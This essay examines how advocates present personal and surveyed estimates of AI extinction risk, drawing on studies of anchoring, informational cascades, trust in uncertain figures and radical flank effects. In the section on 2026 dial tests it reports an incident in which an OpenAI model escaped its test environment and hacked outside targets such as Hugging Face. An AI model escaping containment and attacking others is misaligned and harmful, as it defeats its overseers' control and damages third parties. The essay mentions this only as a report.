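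She can reasonably insist on saying what experts disagree about. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepted that the Boykoffs had found a real problem, but complained that they confused what the science says with what ought to be done. Scientists agreed strongly about some aspects of climate change and disagreed about others, and the writer wanted journalists to treat the two differently. The same advice applies to AI, because "experts disagree about AI risk" hides how many of Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned.

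MacAskill's own review of the book shows how easily this happens. His review, posted on X, had over 100,000 views and mostly covered what he thought was wrong with the argument. Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concluded that MacAskill was more or less calling on governments to "sit back and let it happen". MacAskill answered, "I really don't think that!" Shlegeris and others thought Bensinger had badly misread the review, and Bensinger added notes to his post pointing readers to the correction. But MacAskill had some sympathy with the complaint that his review had not conveyed how worried he was, since many readers would not know his broader views. He was happy to add that having the option to slow AI development would be extremely valuable.

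People on a specialist forum can leave their points of agreement unstated. In a comment on Raemon's post, Drake Thomas said that he argues about the disputed points with LessWrong readers, but argues that AI is insanely dangerous when he is among people who just think it is cool. He thought it reasonable to expect writers addressing a broad public to state the shared alarm as well.

### Guesses with a percent sign

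Some critics reject both personal estimates and surveys of estimates because they think neither has any basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is induction from similar events, which is how insurers use past accidents to estimate a driver's risk. They argue that human extinction by AI has no similar past events to draw on, because animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are almost no guide to whether people will lose control of a superintelligence.

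The second way to estimate a risk is to deduce it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for large asteroids because they understand the physics and have records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They object to governments using such forecasts, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better explanation than a hunch. They don't mind academics or companies making them.

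Tetlock has argued that even surprising political events, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, belong to useful reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree but think extinction by AI is far more unusual than any of Tetlock's examples.

They also doubt that a good forecasting record would help. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never answers below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, the better forecaster would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. That assumes the two forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, their scores would differ only when the true probability was below 1%, and something like a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. Nobody has a record that long either, so a forecaster could easily have a habit of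 overestimating rare disasters without anyone noticing.

Gold and Shendruk make the same objection for a general audience. Gold thinks giving a probability implies expertise and evidence, and that people can warn about AI without "made-up" figures. Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", supported by the speaker's reputation instead of data. She adds that combining many baseless numbers produces another baseless number.

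Advocates can reply that a subjective probability states how strongly someone believes something, more clearly than words do, and was never supposed to measure the world. MacAskill's review, for example, called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". When Shlegeris asked about this phrase, Bensinger said it might have been a polite way of describing a 1 in 10,000 chance. Shlegeris understood MacAskill's figure to be about 5%, which is 500 times as high, and MacAskill says he has given a range of 1–10%. A number in the review would have prevented this misunderstanding, though one case doesn't prove a general rule, and Bensinger was partly misled by an old impression that MacAskill didn't worry much about near-term catastrophes.

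Gold accepts much of this reply. He agrees that subjective probabilities can help people compare their beliefs and update them as they learn more. He objects to announcing these probabilities to the public, because the public will mistake them for findings. A speaker can reduce that danger by calling her figure a guess and giving her reasons.

The spread of estimates needs a similar label. A survey measures what its respondents believe, so "the median researcher says 5%" is a finding about researchers, and shortening it to "there is a 5% chance" is misleading. Shendruk is right that averaging can't create evidence that none of the respondents had. But an advocate who gives the whole spread at least shows her audience how far apart informed people's guesses are.

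Forecasts without numbers still have the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. "Everyone dies" is a more confident forecast than Hubinger's 10%, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no record of past extinctions to base it on either.

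## Whether published estimates anchor newcomers

Even if an advocate calls her estimate a guess and explains her reasons, listeners may remember little besides the number. The risk is greatest with newcomers, who have no estimate of their own to compare with hers. If they move closer to a prominent person's estimate than the reasons justify, their beliefs will be poorly founded, and their community will seem to contain many people who independently concluded that doom is likely when most of them are repeating one person's estimate.

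### Persuasion, deference and anchoring

Suppose a newcomer who would have put the risk at 10% hears a well-known founder of the field put it at 90%, and afterwards says 50%. The founder's arguments may have convinced her, in which case she would have raised her estimate about as much if he had never mentioned a number. Or she may have found the arguments hard to judge and deferred to his expertise, in which case a stranger's 90% would not have changed her estimate. Or hearing the number may have shifted her estimate towards it regardless of who said it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

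Persuasion and deference are reasonable ways to learn if the arguments are good or the expert is reliable. Anchoring is not, because it works even with numbers that everyone knows are meaningless. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations were higher or lower than that number, and estimated each quantity. The median estimate for African countries was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

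People can also anchor on part of a calculation. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Bar-Hillel in which people chose between two bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other was on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, though it wins only 48% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the 90% and adjusting too little. Someone who hears that death is 95% likely if anyone builds superintelligence could make the same mistake. To estimate the overall risk, she has to lower the 95% to allow for the chance that nobody builds it, and she probably won't lower it enough.

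Estimates of extinction from AI seem especially easy to shift. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities written as odds, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The new format and the examples may both have contributed, so the drop doesn't measure anchoring alone. But people whose answers can move that far have hardly any settled estimate that would keep them from adopting a founder's.

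### How one estimate can look like ten

Suppose a founder puts the risk at 90%, and nine newcomers would each say 10% if they had never heard his estimate. Without his influence, the mean of the ten estimates would be (90 + 9 × 10)/10, or 18%. If each newcomer hears his estimate first and moves halfway towards it, they all say 50%, and the mean is (90 + 9 × 50)/10, or 54%.

| | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
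|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers answer alone | 18% | 10% | 24 points |
| Newcomers move halfway to the founder | 54% | 50% | 12 points |

A survey taken afterwards would find that all ten people put the chance of doom at at least 50%, and that they disagreed half as much as before. The founder's opinion originally made up a tenth of the group's mean. It now makes up 55%, and each newcomer's own opinion makes up 5%. Using the median would not help, because the founder has shifted that too.

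The value of the 54% figure as evidence depends on why the newcomers moved. If they examined the founder's arguments and agreed, it reflects ten people's judgement of those arguments, but if they anchored, it mostly reflects one person's opinion. The survey result would be the same in either case. Anchoring may still have moved the newcomers closer to the truth, since the founder could be right. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that social influence can help or harm a crowd, depending on how diverse and accurate its members were initially. The objection to anchoring is therefore that it will lead outsiders to overestimate how much independent evidence the group has, whether or not its answer is right.

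This can happen even if everyone reasons perfectly. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) imagine people who decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private clue and can see earlier people's decisions, but not their clues. The first person follows her clue, so the second can infer it. If his own clue agrees, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he flips a coin. If the first two people make the same choice, the third should copy them whatever her own clue says, because their choices together outweigh it. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from her choice, so he copies too, as does everyone after him, in what is called an informational cascade.

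If each clue is right 70% of the time, their formula implies that about 25% of very long queues settle on the wrong choice. That is only slightly better than a person acting alone, who would be wrong 30% of the time. If hundreds of people pooled their clues, they would almost never be wrong.

A slightly better-informed leader can make the crowd wrong more often. If the first person's clue is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second person should always copy the first, and so should everyone after, so the whole crowd is wrong 29% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such leaders "fashion leaders". A founder who has thought about AI for decades fits the description well when speaking to people who have just heard of the problem.

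In the model, if people could see one another's clues as well as their choices, enough contrary clues would eventually change the crowd's mind. This is a reason for advocates to publish their arguments along with their conclusions. A small amount of new public information can also break a cascade, because it rests on the evidence of the first few people, however many have joined since. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2024 review of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, notes that watching others can pool information efficiently but can also block learning completely.

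Cascades are more of a danger when people decide whether to join a campaign or change careers than when they state a P(doom). People in the model can only adopt or reject, and a footnote in the 1992 paper mentions a result by another economist, Lee, that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range. A P(doom) is chosen from such a range, so a newcomer who moves from 10% to 50%, rather than to 90%, still reveals something about what she thought before.

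Even with exact numbers, seeing other people's answers can make a crowd look more reliable than it is. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues divided 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered six factual questions five times each. One question was how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. After each round, students saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and no one else's answers for the remaining two. The experimenters paid for accuracy, so nobody gained by conforming.

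When the students could see others' answers, their own moved much closer together, but the groups' collective error did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, so an observer would have had to count about one more answer on each side of the middle to be sure of including it. The students nevertheless grew more confident.

Unlike P(doom), Swiss murder statistics have a known answer. On these questions, most first guesses were too low, but a few huge ones raised the average, so seeing it moved some groups slightly closer to the truth. But the experiment probably understates a founder's influence, because Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left out leaders, persuasion and all other social pressures.

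### The Harvard book talk

The best direct evidence on how an audience responds to a MIRI leader comes from a public talk Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He presented the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

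In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report on anonymous surveys they gave the audience at the start and end of the event. The main question came from the 2023 survey of AI researchers and was about the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies go ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

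The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares summarise as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change sound larger than it was, since the mean, using the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. The size of the shift depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

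| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One further attendee had heard nothing at all about it.)

The fall in the experts' estimates is weak evidence because it comes from only two people. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, both would have moved down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments.

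People also became more confident in their estimates, with the share who were very or completely confident rising from 17% to 28%. Average confidence rose by 0.3 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among people with little earlier familiarity, the largest rise of any group. People who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as further evidence that these people had updated their beliefs. But the Zurich students also became more confident after seeing only one another's guesses, so greater confidence does not show that arguments changed people's estimates.

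Larger shifts among newcomers also do not show whether anchoring was the cause. Newcomers heard the most new arguments, but they also had the most reason to defer to Soares and the fewest other numbers in mind. Kestin and Soares do not report whether he gave a percentage. If he didn't, the audience could have anchored only on something vaguer, such as the certainty in the book's title.

The study had no control group, so there is no way to know how answers would have changed after an hour with a different speaker or with no talk. The audience chose to attend, and 93% of those surveyed already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, and add that people who had just heard an argument for high risk may have felt pressure to report it. Soares also gave the talk himself,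 so he was co-writing a study of his own work.

Another weakness of the familiarity measure is that attendees reported their familiarity only afterwards. Those who had just learned a lot might have decided that they had known little before. This could by itself produce some of the link between low familiarity and large shifts.

Still, the results give a rough idea of how far one evening moves people. If Soares's own answer was above 95%, attendees with little familiarity moved about a quarter of the way towards it from near 50%. In the earlier example, newcomers who moved a quarter of the way from 10% to the founder's 90% would each say 30%, and the group's mean would be 36%. That is well below 54%, but twice the mean of the answers they would have given alone.

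### An experiment that could tell them apart

To separate persuasion, deference and anchoring, researchers would have to recruit people who know little about AI risk and assign them at random to different groups. Five groups would be enough for a start:

| Group | What people see before giving an estimate |
|---|---|
| Control | A neutral description of advanced AI |
| Arguments | The description, plus arguments on both sides without numbers |
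| Wheel | The description, plus a 90 from a wheel they watch spin |
| Founder | The description, plus a named founder's estimate of 90%, without his reasons |
| Spread | The description, plus ten experts' estimates |

Comparing the arguments group with the control group would measure persuasion, and comparing the wheel group with the control group would measure anchoring. Any extra movement in the founder group would show how much people defer to him. Researchers could add a group that gets both the founder's number and his reasons, and another that hears a sceptic with equally good credentials say 1%. They should ask everyone again a month later, since an effect that disappears by then matters less.

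The experiment would not be very expensive. If answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the 6-point shift at Harvard. Five groups would require about 2,000 people, many fewer than some opinion polls use.

### Whether MIRI's estimates have spread

There is little direct evidence that newcomers have adopted the estimates of MIRI's founders. The fullest statement of the worry that they have is *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published in 2022, soon after Yudkowsky published an essay saying that humanity could hope only to "die with dignity". The writer thought that a decent number of people had become more frightened than they needed to be, partly through "deference cascades", and worried most about new members of the community, who might not know how widely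 views differed. The writer based this on personal impressions and unspecified anecdotes.

In later reflections on the post, the same writer offered a better argument. The writer said that Yudkowsky's essay had caused a big reaction despite containing no substantial new arguments, and couldn't imagine a similar essay by anyone else having nearly as much impact. If so, people were responding to the fact that Yudkowsky believed it, which is evidence of deference. But nobody measured their P(doom) before and after, so the reaction doesn't show that their estimates changed. Some were surely alarmed that a founder had given up hope, and others wrote to disagree.

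The post's writer also questioned whether Yudkowsky's numbers deserve special deference, recalling that in 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would cause extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The writer admitted picking these examples because they were bad predictions.

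One critic replied that people should expect pioneers to have mixed records, and should defer to them mainly about which ideas to take seriously, not about exact probabilities. The writer answered that the community already took AI risk seriously, and that it now mattered a great deal whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

Gowers's experience is close to what the critic recommended. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation, never released, with Yudkowsky, the most famous pessimist in the field. His main objection then was that AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone. The conversation did not bring him round to Yudkowsky's view. By his own account he took the risk much less seriously than Yudkowsky did, and until recently he still worried more about climate change. In the autumn of 2026 he read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day and found it better than reviews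 had led him to expect. He describes the debate as layers of arguments, replies and replies to those replies, and admits that his earlier objections belonged to the bottom layer. He was still far too uncertain to argue for a particular position.

Gowers is an eminent mathematician with the training and time to check an argument, so he may be unusually hard to anchor. But even he had trouble separating what he had worked out for himself from what he had read.

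People with established views seem to change them much less. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament rewarded participants for writing rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. If this is typical, an audience's first encounter with the subject matters more than later ones, because the estimate people form then may be hard to shift.

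### Ranges anchor too

Reporting the range of expert views does not avoid anchoring, because the range also gives listeners numbers to anchor on. A listener who hears "between 1% and 99%" may settle near the middle, and one who hears that the median researcher says 5% may settle near that. Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw only the group's average, their estimates shifted so that the truth lay nearer the edge of their range than when they saw every answer. An advocate who wants to limit anchoring should therefore show many individual estimates instead of a single summary figure.

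People's estimates are still open to influence when advocates keep quiet about numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, a few examples about lightning and presidents, together with a new answer format, changed people's estimates more than any advocate could expect to. In practice, advocates are choosing between anchors, and a median drawn from hundreds of researchers reflects more people's thinking than one founder's number does. That advantage shrinks if the researchers have been copying one another.

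An advocate who gives a personal estimate can also try to make it easier to question by explaining the reasoning behind it. *Will AI end everything?*, the text of a talk, gives a probability but mostly explains how the speaker thinks about the problem. The most common feedback was that it helped people feel they could think about the question themselves instead of deferring. Such feedback comes only from people who choose to give it, and people can feel independent while staying close to the speaker's number. But a listener who sees the steps can at least reject one and work out how the estimate would change.

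Advocates also can't replace personal estimates altogether with ranges of views, because every range is made up of personal estimates. Without those estimates, people would have to guess one another's views, which they do badly. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk.

Confidential surveys can supply the estimates without exposing newcomers to a famous person's number, but readers can't check an anonymous respondent's track record. The case against deferring to Yudkowsky, for example, relied on predictions he had made publicly under his own name.

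The critic of the post about Yudkowsky argued for disclosing independent impressions. If people mostly share estimates they have already adjusted for others' opinions, the critic said, everyone ends up deferring to people who are themselves deferring.

### Writing down a number first

Lorenz and colleagues concluded that researchers should collect people's estimates before showing them anyone else's. A speaker can do the same by asking the audience to write down a probability before she mentions hers. In the founder example, the nine newcomers would each write 10%, and anyone who surveyed the group later could report that its mean rose from 18% to 54% after he spoke.

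Recording people's first estimates does not stop them from converging later, as the Zurich students did after each gave a first answer alone. But with a record, nobody will mistake the later agreement for separate conclusions. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a group can do better if it hides the early decisions until a number of people have made theirs, and that it can help if the best-informed people decide last. A discussion group could do both by collecting everyone's estimate on paper and asking its most respected member to speak last.

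People who have followed the debate for years can no longer give an uninfluenced estimate, but surveys could ask for their independent impression as well as their all-things-considered estimate, and ask whose numbers they already knew. A complete beginner's first guess is weak evidence about AI, since it could be 2% or 1 in 30 million depending on the form of the question. It can still serve as a baseline for measuring how much a speaker changed the beginner's mind. But few beginners get to guess before seeing an estimate, because most people hear about P(doom) from a headline or a book cover that already gives someone else's.

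## Whether high estimates cost advocates, moderates and policy work their credibility

Herd expected the public to think poorly of anyone who gave an estimate of doom close to 100%, and he expected the damage to spread from MIRI to everyone who urges caution. His prediction combines three claims: the public will trust the speaker less, it will trust moderate researchers less because they seem to be on the same side, and policy work will become harder. Any of these could be true without the others. A speaker might damage her own reputation but make her moderate colleagues look sensible by comparison, or officials might trust her and still refuse to do what she asks.

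### Uncertainty and disagreement

The most direct test of the first claim would compare trust in a speaker who puts the risk of extinction at 99% with trust in one who puts it at 10%, but nobody seems to have run it. Researchers have often studied whether people trust communicators less for admitting uncertainty. If people do, a confident estimate has an advantage over a range.

The best evidence comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the number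 and read that there was some uncertainty around it and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who had written the report.

The table pools the main results of the four online experiments. It shows how much lower trust was, in standard deviations, than among people who saw only the number.

| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
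|---|---|---|
| Range around the number | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Uncertainty stated in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.55 means that about 65% of the time, a random person who saw only the number would trust it more than a random person who read the verbal warning would. For a drop of 0.03, the figure is 51%, which is close to chance.

One of the experiments used migration figures, a contested subject in Britain, and people reacted to the uncertainty the same way whether or not they liked immigration. On the BBC site, some readers of a live article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, while others also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians about as much as the others did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on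 public trust*, found much the same when they gave Covid-19 statistics to 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

So an advocate probably gains little trust by hiding uncertainty. The results also suggest that it is better to report expert views as a central estimate with a range than to say, like Herd, that "we collectively just don't know", which resembles the verbal warning that reduced trust the most. In another of the online experiments, readers trusted a figure less if they saw only that unemployment had fallen by "between 17,000 and 215,000", but not significantly less if they also saw the central estimate of 116,000. By analogy, an advocate should avoid a bare "1% to 99%" and could instead say that the median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and that the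 middle half of the experts answered between 0.25% and 12%.

The analogy is loose because these were estimates of present or past facts, such as the number of unemployed people, while P(doom) is a forecast. The ranges also reflected measurement error, whereas P(doom) estimates vary because experts disagree, and people seem to react worse to disagreement than to measurement error.

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, reviewed 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and sorted them by the kind of uncertainty shown. By their count, ranges and probabilities either helped or made no difference, although their table lists a 1995 study in which a range raised trust but made the source look less expert. Most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility or less belief in the message, came from experiments that showed disagreement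 among experts or in the evidence. They never found an overall benefit from showing disagreement. They suggest that people dislike conflict more than vagueness, and that disagreement, unlike other kinds of uncertainty, directly shows that some experts or evidence contradict the claim.

This counts against reporting only the spread of expert views, but the harm is probably small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined the results of 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. They found that disagreement worsened attitudes to the message by 0.12 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on credibility. Ranges worsened attitudes by 0.15, a less favourable result than Gustafson and Rice had found, though it came from only three comparisons. Admitting the limits of scientific knowledge raised credibility by 0.09.

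The effect of disagreement also depends on what the advocate wants people to believe. In many of these experiments the message was reassuring or settled, such as that vaccines are safe, and disagreement gave people a reason to doubt it. Herd's message is that nobody knows whether superintelligence would kill everyone, and he uses expert disagreement as evidence. Hearing that experts are split should make listeners more worried if they had assumed AI was harmless and less worried if they had believed MIRI.

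People may also use disagreement to confirm what they already think. Gustafson and Rice describe a study in which news of a scientific dispute over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. In another, researchers told people that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Higher agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among those who didn't, possibly because near-unanimity looked to them like collusion. An advocate speaking to people who distrust experts might therefore do better by admitting that experts disagree.

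### Scientists who take a side

Advocates also call for action, and many scientists fear they will lose their reputation for objectivity if they do the same. John Kotcher, who had spent four years as a communications officer at the US National Academy of Sciences, told Eos that scientific institutions put a lot of pressure on their members to avoid anything resembling advocacy (*Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*).

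In 2014, Kotcher and his colleagues tested whether the fear was justified. One of them describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him promoting an interview he had given. Depending on the version, he only described new evidence, called for action on climate change in general, or called for a specific policy.

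Wilson's credibility did not noticeably fall when he called for action, or even when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants. It fell only when he argued for building more nuclear plants. His advocacy did not noticeably lower opinions of scientists in general. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other people did, whether or not he advocated anything.

The result should reassure an advocate who wants to recommend a policy, but it is weaker evidence about whether stating a high P(doom) costs credibility. A MIRI researcher who tells the public that everyone will almost certainly die is making a prediction that most experts in her field would reject, and nothing in the account suggests that Wilson did the same. Participants also saw only a post about an interview, not the interview itself. The publisher's announcement, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy*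 (2017), reports that Simon Donner, a scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed it but warned that it was not "a green light" for scientists to speak without thinking about the consequences.

### Messages about extinction

Recent tests of messages about AI are more relevant, though they mostly measure persuasion instead of trust. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from campaigning and policy organisations, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

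Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. They think a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" attracts attention but then makes people defensive, because people avoid reminders of their own death.

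The survey did not measure defensiveness, so this explanation comes from general psychology. One of the six themes also had to rank last even if all were persuasive, so the ranking can't show that talk of extinction puts people off. The PauseAI campaigner had found that other complaints don't necessarily recruit people either. A personal estimate of doom and a range of expert estimates are both about extinction, so the ranking gives an advocate no reason to prefer one to the other.

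A second set of tests is more useful for that choice. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes how the script changed between two rounds. In the first round, the script told people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

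Before the second round, the public learned the full extent of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the leaders' warnings with this story. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Participants had seen the danger as conjecture in the first round but now found it plausible.

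Engagious does not report scores or the number of participants, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the comparison suggests that personal estimates and expert surveys share a weakness. Both offer someone else's belief as the reason to worry, which works only if the listener respects that person. An advocate who can point to something an AI system has done depends less on her own credibility or anyone else's.

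### Whether radicals help or hurt their moderate allies

The second claim in Herd's prediction is about people who never gave an extreme estimate. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% might lose credibility because the public confuses her views with MIRI's, or gain it because she sounds reasonable next to MIRI. Sociologists call the effect of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderates a radical flank effect, which is negative in the first case and positive in the second.

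History is a poor guide to which is more common, because cause and effect are hard to separate. A radical group might help moderates succeed, or it might turn radical because the moderates are already succeeding and getting all the attention. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) therefore used two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change.

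Participants in the climate experiment first read one of four descriptions of a group called Climate Action Today. Its agenda was either moderate, phasing out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, or radical, ending all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its tactics were either moderate, such as peaceful marches, or radical, such as damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated both groups.

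Radical tactics slightly increased support for the moderate group, which averaged 73.2 points when Climate Action Today threw stones and 69.3 when it marched. The difference was about 0.14 standard deviations, and it was about the same size in the animal rights experiment. The moderate group had not changed, but people saw it as less radical by comparison and identified with it more.

A radical agenda made almost no difference to support for the moderates. Averaged across both kinds of tactics, support for the moderate group was 71.5 points when Climate Action Today wanted to end fossil fuels within a year and 71.0 when it wanted to end them within 15 years. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda made people identify slightly more with the moderate group but did not significantly increase their support for it.

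The radical group itself lost support for both its demands and its tactics. In the animal rights experiment, demanding a complete end to eating animals lowered its support by 1.9 points on the scale, about twice the 0.95-point drop from radical tactics.

MIRI's agenda is radical, since it wants a worldwide halt, but it pursues that agenda through books, talks and briefings. The protesters who planned to blockade OpenAI's office come closer to radical tactics. If the experiments carry over to AI, MIRI's demands will reduce its own support but have little effect on moderate researchers. However, the experiments varied a group's agenda and tactics, not how certain it was of disaster, so even this comparison goes beyond what they tested.

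Simpson and colleagues also point out that their design favoured a positive effect. People read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast obvious, and nobody was trying to blur it. The researchers expect moderates to do worse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are the same. MacAskill's story of the potential donor suggests that people may already confuse moderates with radicals in AI. A moderate researcher can reduce this risk by saying plainly where she disagrees with MIRI. The moderate groups in the study never distanced themselves from the radicals, and Simpson and colleagues think the benefit might have been even larger if they had.

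### September 2026

The most public test of an extinction estimate so far began around 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. His post on X accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. He also wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

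Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, then publicly backed Coxon in the post that put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. According to Axios, his support made the warning far more explosive. Other researchers soon joined in. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported on 10 September that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

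Some critics called Hubinger's post a terrible blunder by someone responsible for Anthropic's reputation, which assumes that he meant what he wrote. Others made the incompatible charge that it was fear marketing, meant to make Anthropic's products seem powerful a few weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. A third group, including Gold and Shendruk, objected that such numbers have no basis. Hinton had similarly told CNN in August that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", though he gave 10–20% himself.

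Hubinger's figure was far above the 2% that LEAP's experts gave for a catastrophe by 2050, but it was moderate by the standards of safety researchers. The median at the February 2026 meeting of leaders in existential risk was 25%, although for a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. The highest figure in Scribner's list of published estimates is 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The reaction therefore can't show how the public would treat someone who is nearly certain of doom.

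Herd thought a 50% chance of everyone dying would be alarming enough, and in this case a figure of just over 10% was. Axios explained that researchers may use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty, but that hardly anyone would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. However, giving a moderate figure did not protect Hubinger from ridicule or suspicion, so lowering their estimates may not spare other advocates such attacks.

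His job also makes the episode hard to apply to MIRI. Someone who works for an AI company has inside knowledge, and people may find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's interests. But that person can also be accused of using fear to market the company's AI. An advocate at a nonprofit doesn't face that accusation, although she might have a book to sell, and she lacks the insider's authority.

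Yudkowsky and Soares's book had been on sale for a year, and its near-certainty about doom had not stopped people from taking a much lower estimate seriously. This is some evidence against the idea that MIRI had already made audiences unwilling to listen to moderates, but it is weak because many of the people who saw Coxon's post had probably never heard of MIRI.

### Polls before and after

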